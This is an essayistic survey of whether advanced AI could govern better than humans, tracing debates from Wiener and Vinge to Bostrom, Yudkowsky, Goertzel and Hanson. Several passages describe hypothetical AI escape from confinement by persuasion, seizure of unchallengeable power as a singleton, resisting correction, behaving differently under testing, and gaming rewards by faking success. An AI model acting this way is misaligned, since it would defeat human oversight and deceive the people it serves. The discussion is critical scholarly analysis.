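# Whether advanced AI can be selected or built to govern human affairs better than humans

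## What the question asks

The question is whether advanced AI could govern people better than people govern themselves, and it belongs partly to political philosophy and partly to AI research. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including governing. Some writers hold that at least a few possible minds would rule better than any human government does. Their critics mostly reply that the hard part is finding or building such a mind and knowing that the attempt has succeeded. Another objection is that even a ruler with excellent judgement may have no right to rule.

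The idea is much older than computers. Socrates argued that the wise have a special claim to power but, as the philosopher David Estlund points out in *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), avoided the authoritarian conclusion by denying that anybody was wise enough. People later considered whether machines could be wise enough, including in a 1998 discussion of the singularity, a predicted period of very fast change after the creation of minds smarter than human. By late 2026, people sharply disagreed about "handover", a deliberate transfer of final control over human affairs from people to AI.

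### The work of governing

A city council with 100 million dollars to spend on housing this year has to set its aims, which might be getting people off the street, holding down rents for families already in the city, or adding homes that will matter only in ten years. It has to settle conflicts, such as those between the residents of a quiet district and the people who would like to move there. It has to predict whether a rent subsidy will end up with tenants or with their landlords. It also has to decide individual cases, such as whether a particular family qualifies for a flat. Finally, someone has to enforce the rules by fining landlords who ignore the building code and collecting the tax that funds the spending.

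These tasks differ in how anyone could tell who is good at them. A forecast of next year's rents can be checked against actual rents. Estlund uses the example of a car mechanic to explain why skill at choosing aims can't be judged the same way. A mechanic who gets the car running smoothly has shown skill, because everyone agrees that cars should run smoothly. Politicians can raise or lower taxes and toughen or soften criminal sentences, but people disagree about which they should do. So a system might forecast rents far better than any council and still be no better at deciding whom the budget should help.

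One way round this is to divide the labour. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) describe a proposal in which people list what an institution should achieve and an AI system designs it. They also cite a study in which a simple learning algorithm could have made a tax rebate programme more effective. The result is modest, but it is a clear example of finding better means to a given end. However, choosing the means also involves choosing between aims. A planner told only to house as many families as possible will favour small flats on cheap land at the edge of the city. This disadvantages large families and people with jobs in the centre, though nobody decided that it should.

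### Adviser, official, ruler

How much this matters depends on the AI's job. An AI adviser makes recommendations, and a person decides. An AI official makes binding decisions within limits that people set and can change. A final ruler makes decisions that nobody can overrule. For the housing budget, an adviser would give the council a ranked list of projects, and an official would approve or refuse families' applications under the council's rules, subject to appeal. A ruler would decide the budget's size and purpose, and whether to keep the council.

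In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. In April 2026 the country announced a plan to give AI a role closer to that of an official. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets a target of moving half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Agentic AI systems carry out chains of actions on their own. The press release leaves open which decisions the software will make.

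An AI system's official title is a poor guide to its role in government. Albania's government made the AI system Diella a minister in 2025, but under the procurement model that Prime Minister Edi Rama presented in November 2026, technology supports every stage while humans make the decisions, according to the official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to draw firms' records from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. On that description it is an adviser, although an adviser that assesses every bid may shape the outcome about as much as the person who signs. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) describes this shift more generally, noting that people often end up reviewing a system's recommendations instead of working out solutions themselves. Their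 review may not be thorough, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, cites early evidence that reliance on AI encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

An AI official would have human precedents. Elected governments leave interest rates to central banks and constitutional questions to courts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that such delegation works because the legislature or the voters can watch the body, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost worries that a vastly more capable agent would reverse this relationship, because it would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. An AI official could then become a ruler without any change to its formal role.

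*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a useful test for where that line falls. It proposes a framework for moving decisions about AI from single companies or governments to democratic processes, and it distinguishes between informing a decision, making a binding one, and "metagovernance", which is deciding how decisions get made. These distinctions apply equally well when power moves from people to AI. For example, if an official's power to make binding decisions lapses after two years unless a council renews it, the council is the ruler because it controls the renewal.

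The far end of the range is the singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level with no rival able to overrule it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says it could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine, which might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise stay almost invisible in daily life. A singleton could solve coordination problems, stopping arms races that separate states cannot stop. But its mistakes could be harder to correct. Rivals overtake a badly run state, its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform, whereas none of these corrections operates under a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton, once formed, might last for ever. Full handover to one AI system would create a singleton, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.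 I don't believe him*, calls the belief that humanity should do this "handoverism".

### Three claims that come apart

Arguments for government by AI tend to conflate three claims that need different kinds of support. The existence claim is that at least one possible AI would govern better than humans do. The selection claim is that people could reliably pick or build such an AI and know they had done so. The authority claim is that such an AI would have the right to rule, or that people ought to let it rule.

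Estlund made similar distinctions in 1993 about rule by human experts. He was willing to grant that political questions have better and worse answers (denying it, he wrote, is "deep and exotic business") and that a few people know those answers much better than the rest. The case for expert rule also requires that enough non-experts can recognise the experts. Estlund summed up this problem as "Who will know the knowers?" and thought it the weakest point in the case.

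Suppose twenty AI systems bid to run a city's housing budget, all with fluent plans and plausible forecasts, and one of them really would do better than the council over the next decade. The existence claim is then true, but the selection claim is false, because the council cannot identify the right system from anything it can examine today. Estlund's argument suggests that this problem is general. To confirm that an expert is right, others would have to reach the same answer independently, and then they would not need the expert. That requirement seems too strong for forecasting, where a record of past success is enough. But Estlund does not need it to hold everywhere. He needs only that reasonable people may disagree about who has political wisdom, even if some people can sometimes recognize it.

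Suppose the city solves this problem by letting one system run the budget in half of its districts for ten years, and those districts do better by measures that residents of every party accept. Then the company that owns the system takes over the other half without asking anyone. Existence and selection both hold here, but it is hard to see how they give the company or the system a right to do that. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a post for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argued that if being right were enough, one could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is correct. In his view, a claim to expertise justifies power only if it is acceptable across a wide range of reasonable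 views, including mistaken ones.

Conversely, a fairly elected council has the right to spend its budget badly. Some philosophers, however, tie authority more closely to performance. On Joseph Raz's account, which Rost sets out, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have, so a good enough record could go far toward justifying the authority. Even then, people must be able to judge the record for themselves, which raises the selection problem again.

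### What "select" and "build" mean for trained systems

In older benefits software, a programmer wrote a line of code that qualified families below a certain income, and an auditor could find and read it. Present AI systems contain no such line. They learn from examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or "weight". When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers train the model this way on enormous collections of text, images and other material, then continue with post-training, which includes more training on chosen examples and on feedback about the model's answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

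In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares developers to gardeners, who choose the species, the water and the trellis but cannot dictate the plant's exact shape. The finished system contains billions of numbers, and the people who trained it cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another.

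So "building" a good ruler would mean setting the conditions of training and hoping that the right dispositions result. This effort to make an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend is called alignment. "Selecting" one would mean training several systems, watching how they behave and keeping the best. But behaviour is weak evidence of whether a system can be trusted, which matters most in a ruler. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good conduct in a test may not carry over. Amodei puts his hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these systems. In April 2025 he expected it to become a reliable way to diagnose them within five to ten years.

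Capability has moved much faster than that. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a major mathematical problem that had been open for a century and a half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, called AI abilities "jagged" because systems succeeded on very hard tests but failed at some basic tasks. That description still holds a year later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, the 3 December issue of a weekly survey of AI news, judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Whether such systems already count as advanced AI depends on how well they would do the work of government. A proof is little evidence of that, because mathematicians can check it line by line and nobody can check a housing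 policy, especially its aims, in the same way.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition, a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He expected it to design still better machines in a runaway "intelligence explosion". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts the explosion, partly because good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. His doubts about how far and how fast machine intelligence will grow mostly don't affect the existence claim, since an AI could govern better than humans without arriving suddenly or being vastly more intelligent than they are.

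### Better than which government?

Judging whether AI could govern better than humans requires a standard for good government and an alternative to compare the AI with. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) offers a reasonable starting point for the standard: an arrangement should succeed for the people who live under it, and they must be able to hold it to account. The choice of alternative gets less attention, but it can reverse the answer.

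For example, suppose the council houses 400 families with its 100 million dollars, and an AI system in sole charge would house 600. Suppose also that the best-run city on record housed 700 with the same money, and that the council would house 650 if it kept control and took the system's advice. The AI system would then do better than the council does now, but worse than the best-run city and worse than the council with the system's help.

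Rama's speech on Albanian procurement shows how freely a government can choose among comparisons. The share of procedures without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4%. In 2025, 23% of contracts in Albania had a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Rama also said that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of contracts in Albania and 46% in the EU, though he conceded that the EU's economy has a different structure. The Media and Information Agency published these figures in the speech that promoted Diella, but none of them measures what Diella contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with Albanian procurement over the same period without Diella.

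The natural comparison for AI rule is with actual governments, not a perfect one, because the question is whether the change would help. Rost, who is sceptical of superintelligent rule, applies his tests to existing unelected institutions before applying them to AI, and grants that those institutions do not pass every test perfectly either. But an argument that focuses on corrupt or incompetent governments shows only that people living under them could be better governed, which they might achieve without AI by copying a well-governed neighbour.

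It would be hardest for an AI ruler to outperform a human council with access to the same AI, because any improvement in the AI's forecasts would also help the council. The ruler could do better only if the council's own contribution made decisions worse, for instance because councillors rejected good advice more often than they caught bad advice. That may well happen in some kinds of decision, and experiments can test for it. Voters could also remove the council when it failed, an advantage that the count of families leaves out.

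## Early debates about machine government and the singularity

People were already arguing about government by computer in 1948, when hardly any computers existed. Probably the first true computer in the world, a prototype in Manchester, started running that June. In October the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December the French newspaper Le Monde ran a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, headlined "Vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine). Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first reactions to the book in the general press.

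### Dubarle's machine and Wiener's reply

Dubarle argued that machines could forecast human behaviour, at least as probabilities, because anti-aircraft predictors already calculated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would probably be a few moments later. He thought engineers could build a chess-playing machine without much trouble, and that it would show machines could also choose good moves. He imagined a machine that combined both abilities to gather data on production and markets, predict what would happen next from average human psychology, and work out the state's best decision. It might eventually cover every political decision, in one country or on the whole planet.

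Dubarle's argument rests on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He treated governing as a game with many players and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every area and the only one coordinating all the others. The state would win by playing well, without needing violence, and anyone who played against it would face "either immediate ruin, or planned co-operation", in the translation that Wiener printed in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

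Dubarle doubted that this could happen soon. The volume of data was one obstacle, and another was that the rules of human affairs change as people react to events. He pointed to the Gallup poll's failure in the American election the month before. He thought predictions could stay stable only if most people were unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if they left decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses". Yet he saw the machine's appeal. In the French text, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, it makes up for the obvious inadequacy of existing politicians and institutions.

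Dubarle took the choice of machine for granted. The state would own it, and the machine would pursue the state's goals. But nothing in his design connects winning the game to governing well.

Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a person or a group would use it to control everyone else. He thought leaders could also govern without the machine, through techniques just as indifferent to human possibilities, and he believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing this with game theory. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, made a related point in Le Monde in 1980, when the country had 120,000 automated files on its citizens. He wrote that governing machines make their owners more effective but no wiser. Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprints his article.

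Wiener thought the missing quality was "know-what", the ability to decide what one's purposes should be, as opposed to the know-how for achieving them. He retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener argued that a decision machine that cannot learn would carry out requests just as literally. One that can learn is more like a genie from a bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions people would have made, or ones they could accept. He wrote that people should let a machine decide their conduct only if they had "previously examined the laws of its action" and found its principles acceptable.

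Wiener's condition is an early and demanding version of the selection claim. Reading the code would meet it for old benefits software, but not for a trained system. Wiener partly anticipated this difficulty when he warned that a chess machine that could learn, but did not have the rules of chess built in as fixed constraints, might turn without notice into a machine for doing something else. Governing, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules to build in. By 1960 Wiener also worried that even if people could eventually understand any machine, they might do so long after it had acted.

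### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took as his main subject the machine that acts for itself, which Wiener had set aside. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This intelligence might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would then follow. Good had added the condition that the first such machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but Vinge thought it would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

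Vinge considered the obvious means of control and rejected them. He argued that laws against building such machines would fail because the economic and military advantages are so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else got the machines first. Confinement would fail because the machine would think much faster than its captors. He compares it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years while the captors experienced about five minutes, and would at some point offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Built-in rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would fail because any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

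That last argument matters most for picking a ruler. People might know which machine they ought to choose and still end up with another, because armies and customers would make the choice. However, Vinge gives no argument for his claim that safe behaviour always reduces ability, and sometimes it seems to do the opposite. A treasurer who never steals is no worse at finance, and employers will pay more for one.

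But Vinge also described a future full of "benevolent gods", and he suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human, whose instincts come from millions of years of deadly competition. This is an early form of the existence claim. On selection, he thought people could set only the starting conditions, like someone who triggers an avalanche, and that the right nudge might not be clear. He also noted in passing that software for running team discussions would, in politics, just enforce the power of whoever wrote its rules.

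### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity usually wandered too far for anyone to examine it critically. This debate also wandered, but the participants put forward most of the main positions on whether a superintelligence would rule and what it would want.

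Vinge had called the world after the singularity unknowable. Nick Bostrom replied that if this were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, since nobody could tell what would help. He thought people could predict a good deal from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. Unless its makers made a serious mistake, it would share their values and keep them. Bostrom called this idea the track hypothesis. Each set of values that influential people are likely to hold at the time defines a track, and once the world is on one, it moves towards the state that contains the most of what those values favour. If the builders valued only pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible.

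Bostrom also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rebel and adopt some worthier purpose. That was at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence might care only about turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. (He later developed the thought into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.)

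On this view, selection is mostly a political problem about who builds the machine and what they want. The technical part is avoiding a serious mistake, which sounds manageable. Bostrom later came to treat such a mistake as close to the default outcome rather than an oddity. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) summarises the book as arguing that superintelligence will very probably lead to outcomes like human extinction unless its makers meet extremely particular conditions.

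In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was still a teenager, took nearly the opposite view from Bostrom's. He thought giving an AI any fixed goals was dangerous, because the words in them could change their meaning. An order to serve humans, for example, would be useless if the machine came to count robots as humans. He preferred to give the AI only sound reasoning and let it discover what is good. He argued that superintelligences would be better than people at finding the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated humanity, he thought, their reasons would be so strong that any human raised to their level would agree.

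If that were right, there would be no need to select machines for their values, because every clear enough thinker would arrive at the same ones. But the argument requires morality to be an objective truth that also motivates whoever learns it, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if it was not. In Bostrom's example, a machine could know every moral truth and still go on making park benches. Vinge felt drawn to Yudkowsky's case and distrusted it for that reason, noting that many successful ideologies have presented something as both good and inevitable.

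The physicist Michael Nielsen asked whether such machines would rule at all. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and he thought its arrival highly questionable. He pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and suggested that very intelligent beings may lack the desire or ability to run other people's lives. They may also occupy a different niche, much as humans and bacteria can each be considered the dominant species on Earth. Vinge granted that this was plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck near humanity.

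If Nielsen is right that intelligence brings no wish to govern, people can perhaps live beside superintelligences without having to choose a good one. But they also can't expect a wise machine to start governing by itself. Someone would have to give it that aim, which brings back Bostrom's question of whose aims those are. Nielsen's argument also stops being reassuring if even one of many superintelligences has political ambitions.

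The philosopher Max More accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would depend on companies and people who worked at their own pace. One or even a few such machines would therefore not speed up the world very much. On this view, a superintelligence is a powerful participant in existing institutions, and a bad choice of machine would do damage slowly enough for others to respond, which makes selection less urgent. This reasoning depends on the institutions staying strong enough to refuse to cooperate, which is harder to count on if they come to run on the same machines. Vinge still thought the change would be very fast, though he called a slow one much safer and hoped for it.

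Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, argued that a group could use a new technology to dominate everyone else only under certain conditions. The group would need a large enough lead to stop anyone from developing a rival, and it would have to detect every attempt. There could be no effective defense against the technology, including simply hiding from it. The group would also have to be willing to use it despite desperate counterattacks. The United States had nuclear weapons first and still could not control their spread. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to be different, since competing groups and early prototypes would exist before it. A singleton would require the same conditions, so if he was right, no single AI would easily come to rule the world by being first. Vinge answered with a story in which two states in an arms race are each convinced that the first to build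 a superintelligence wins for good. They take growing risks in the final hours, and neither has time to select an AI carefully.

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and already know a lot about minds in general. Whether humans can understand superhumans matters for selecting a ruler, because people have little chance of judging a candidate whose nature they can't understand. Vinge partly conceded, saying he could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, but whose enormous unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Such a superhuman would make an awkward ruler, because it might be able to explain its decisions only about as well as a person can explain a hunch.

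### From the Sysop to coherent extrapolated volition

Within three years Yudkowsky was writing about how to design an AI that would be friendly to people and stay that way. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) discussed a possible result called the Sysop scenario, named after the system operator who administers a computer network. A superintelligence would act as the operating system for all the matter within human reach. The operating system of a shared computer stops one user's program from overwriting another user's files. Similarly, the Sysop would let people do what they liked with themselves and their own property, but would block any attempt to harm someone against their will.

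The Sysop would enforce its rules perfectly, without police or courts, but someone would still have to choose the rules. They would have to settle whether building a tower that blocks a neighbour's light is a harm, what parents may decide for a child, and how much property each person starts with. These are ordinary political questions, and a programmer who wrote in the answers would be making law for everybody, with no way to repeal it.

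Yudkowsky stopped treating the Sysop as the goal. He gave his later reasons in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), part of a debate with Hanson. He wrote that people are happier when they steer their own lives, and that he now pictured a good superintelligence as one that sets up better rules, fades into the background and disappears when it is no longer needed. But he thought he should not program even this into an AI, since it was only one human's opinion. Goertzel adds that over these years Yudkowsky became increasingly impressed by how hard it would be to define friendliness to humans, and to keep an AI friendly while it improved itself beyond human understanding.

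In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers of an advanced AI should choose a procedure for finding humanity's values and leave the values open. He called the target coherent extrapolated volition. "Volition" here means what a person wants, even if they choose something else by mistake. For example, someone who wants a diamond that is in box B may choose box A because they guess wrong, but their volition is still for box B.

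The procedure starts with everyone alive now. The AI predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further together with others. It tracks how reliable each prediction is, for instance whether a person's improved self could turn out in many different ways or would still hold contradictory wishes. It then compares the results across humanity, acting where wishes strongly agree and holding back where they diverge. Yudkowsky wanted it to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might first settle what should replace the procedure, so it need not govern for long.

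Residents who oppose new flats in a city's housing budget might drop their opposition if they knew how the flats would affect rents and had lived among the people waiting for homes. The procedure would then count their revised wish. But they might understand everything and still prefer a quiet street. If enough disputes are like this, the procedure produces very little, and people are left to govern themselves much as before.

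Yudkowsky intended the scheme to stop any group of programmers from hijacking humanity's future, and to remove a motive for fighting over who builds the AI. It is more inclusive about whose values should rule than Bostrom's track hypothesis, in which the builders' values win. However, it makes selection harder because the makers have to get the procedure exactly right and make sure that it survives the machine's redesign of itself. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered these technical problems at least as deadly as the choice of target. Nobody could check the answer either, because the scheme is designed to reach one that present people have not reached. Yudkowsky considered letting a single person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and veto it. But that person would know less than the extrapolated humanity they were judging, which raises David Estlund's problem of who will know the knowers.

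Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was still asking for "a God to rule over us all". Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a superintelligence which changed the background rules and then withdrew would count as a god only if ageing and death already counted as a malevolent one. This is a fair point about what daily life would feel like, but it is less convincing about power, because people can work to change the effects of ageing and nothing in nature tries to stop them. Whether they could change the new rules would depend on what the superintelligence allowed before it left.

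### Training a machine on human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had suggested something much simpler in 2001. Engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what it had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that these machines were rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. Nobody would have to define a good life, because the first machine would learn what one was from examples.

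Yudkowsky objected that the examples would not determine what the machine learned. He told a story, which he said he could not trace to a first-hand source, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Similarly, he argued, a machine rewarded for smiles would make people happy while it was weak, because it could get smiles no other way. Once powerful enough, it might find it easier to fill the universe with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

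Hibbard answered that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a machine learns continually from the results of its actions. He also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser at least as good as a human, and that no human would mistake a tiny drawing for a happy person. In 2004 he replaced his proposal with a two-layer design in which the machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement.

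Hibbard is right that better training can rule out crude mistakes. But a stronger form of the objection survives, because a machine can distinguish a happy person from a picture of one without that difference affecting what it pursues. Its aims depend on what training rewarded, and the training data may fit several aims equally well. For example, an AI housing official rewarded whenever applicants leave the office looking pleased could learn to find them better flats or to promise flats that don't exist. Its record would look equally good either way until applicants tried to move in. Hibbard's proposal therefore needs both people who can recognise happiness and a machine that learns the concept they have in mind and keeps using it in situations that training never covered. Researchers can now test for that in real systems.

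### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, thought that Yudkowsky's plans would take astounding breakthroughs, and looked for something that engineers might manage in a couple of decades. His argument was that nobody can halt technology, that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that humans are losing the ability to keep watch. A permanent freeze would be undesirable. So the best course might be a limited AI that protects humanity for a while, as a nanny looks after children until they grow up. He gave it these features:

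- intelligence above the human level by about as much as humans are above apes
- access to surveillance systems worldwide, and control of a huge number of robots
- an explicit set of goals, and a design that makes it choose the actions it calculates will best achieve them
- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or quickly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods
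- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
- openness to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals
- a duty to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel, who said he hated bosses, called the idea of the Nanny "odious" but possibly necessary, like government. Among the complaints he had heard, he listed the concern that nobody can state the Nanny's goals precisely, so it might interpret them in a way its makers never intended and then resist correction. He pointed to its duty to stay open to suggestions, but conceded that it might misunderstand this duty too. When a critic asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw just after launch, he answered only "Oops." His main defence was that the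 alternatives are worse. Comparing policies this way is reasonable, but it is less reassuring when one of them cannot be reversed.

Another complaint was that the builders might include a secret override. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, since rivals who suspected one might capture and torture them for the password. This is a strange safeguard, because rivals could suspect an override whether or not one existed. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better, but it requires much of the cooperation between states that the Nanny is supposed to make unnecessary. He also mentioned that one party could install the Nanny without asking anyone.

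Goertzel also had to deal with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI will seek resources and power. Goertzel said that this applied to machines competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But it would have no equals because its instructions tell it to prevent them, so the design already requires it to seek power. Readers of the article raised the more practical problem that several groups might reach human-level AI at about the same time, and the Nanny might not be the strongest.

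The plan's most important assumption about selection is that engineers can write goals into the machine. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have goals that its designers had spelled out, but he acknowledged that a nanny would be harder to build if the first such systems copied the brain and their designers poorly understood how they worked. Today's leading systems do not copy the brain, but they are also poorly understood. The plan also calls for a second selection at the end of the 200 years, when a successor takes over. Goertzel's list requires the successor to be more intelligent, but the doubts about machine government concern other properties. He hoped that people would use the time to learn what else to require.

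### Law instead of a chosen ruler

All these proposals concern the values of a very powerful machine. In a 2009 blog post called "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that people should worry instead about whether such machines would obey the law. Someone choosing a country to retire in usually asks whether it is pleasant and affordable and whether anyone will rob them, not what its inhabitants' deepest values are. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces a passage in which Hanson says that humans living among vastly more capable robots would be in the same position. They would have few useful skills to offer, so they would mostly need the robots to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, people could live comfortably on their investments even though they no longer ran the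 world.

Shared law would protect human savings, because a robot that wanted to seize them would have to weaken the rules that protect its own savings from other robots. People would need to watch whether robots kept contracts and obeyed courts, which is much easier to observe than what any robot ultimately wanted. They would not need to find one mind good enough to trust with everything.

But the protection lasts only while robots would harm their own interests by making an exception for humans. Settler societies often enforced property law among settlers while taking land from Indigenous people, and the settlers' own titles survived. Robots might do the same if they could identify humans as easily as settlers identified them. Hanson's argument also depends on there being many robots of roughly comparable power, which More and Sandberg expected, because a singleton would have no peers to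 keep the peace with and so no reason of its own to maintain the law.

Even in Hanson's world, humans would still have to do some selection. They would have to judge whether the robots would keep obeying the law once humans could no longer enforce it. Good behaviour before then would be only partial evidence, because a robot that obeys to avoid punishment would act the same as one that respects property.

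## The argument that a better ruler exists among possible minds

Early proponents of machine government assumed that some machine could govern well and argued mainly about how to get it. The usual defence of that assumption is that human minds are only a few of the minds that could exist. If minds can vary enormously, it would be a strange coincidence for the best possible rulers all to be human.

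### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds". He wanted researchers to compare minds by what each can and can't do, instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's prediction that the space would have "not two but many extremes", which would mean that minds couldn't be ranked on a single scale from stupid to clever. One mind might forecast rents far better than any minister but be worse than a child at noticing that a tenant is frightened. Besides machines, the space includes extraterrestrial minds and kinds that evolution could have produced but never did, as Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds*.

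In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) expresses the idea mathematically. He assumes that minds are physical processes, so a computer could in principle simulate any of them. Each mind then corresponds to a program, which is a string of zeros and ones and can therefore be read as a whole number. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines one whose favourite number is N, then a copy whose favourite is N+1, and so on. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are a tiny and very uniform group among these possible minds.

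The proof works if a single fact is enough to distinguish two minds, but having infinitely many minds does little to support the case for a better ruler. An endless line of mayors who differ only in their favourite number contains no better mayor than the first. The existence claim requires minds that vary in the qualities that matter for governing. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) more helpfully compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem vastly different but had brains that were nearly identical in structure. Humans also differ greatly in how well they govern, so fairly small changes to a mind can apparently make a large difference to how well it rules.

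In 2008 Yudkowsky considered only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, and noted that there could be about two to the power of a trillion of them. Each one is a chance for a claim about all these minds to be false, and for a claim about at least one of them to be true. The claim that a good ruler exists among them needs only one such mind, so the large number favours it. But extra candidates help only if the task is possible. None of these minds can find the largest prime number, because there isn't one, and having more minds to choose from won't help if governing well includes something equally impossible.

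### The argument in steps

The existence argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly everything people know about rulers comes from humans, who are a small and unusually uniform sample of possible minds.
2. Human rulers often fail because of self-interest, fatigue, narrow attention and short terms in office.
3. Minds do not have to have these failings.
4. A mind could lack them and keep the strengths of good human rulers, such as sound judgement and concern for the people they govern.
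5. So at least one possible mind would govern better than humans do.

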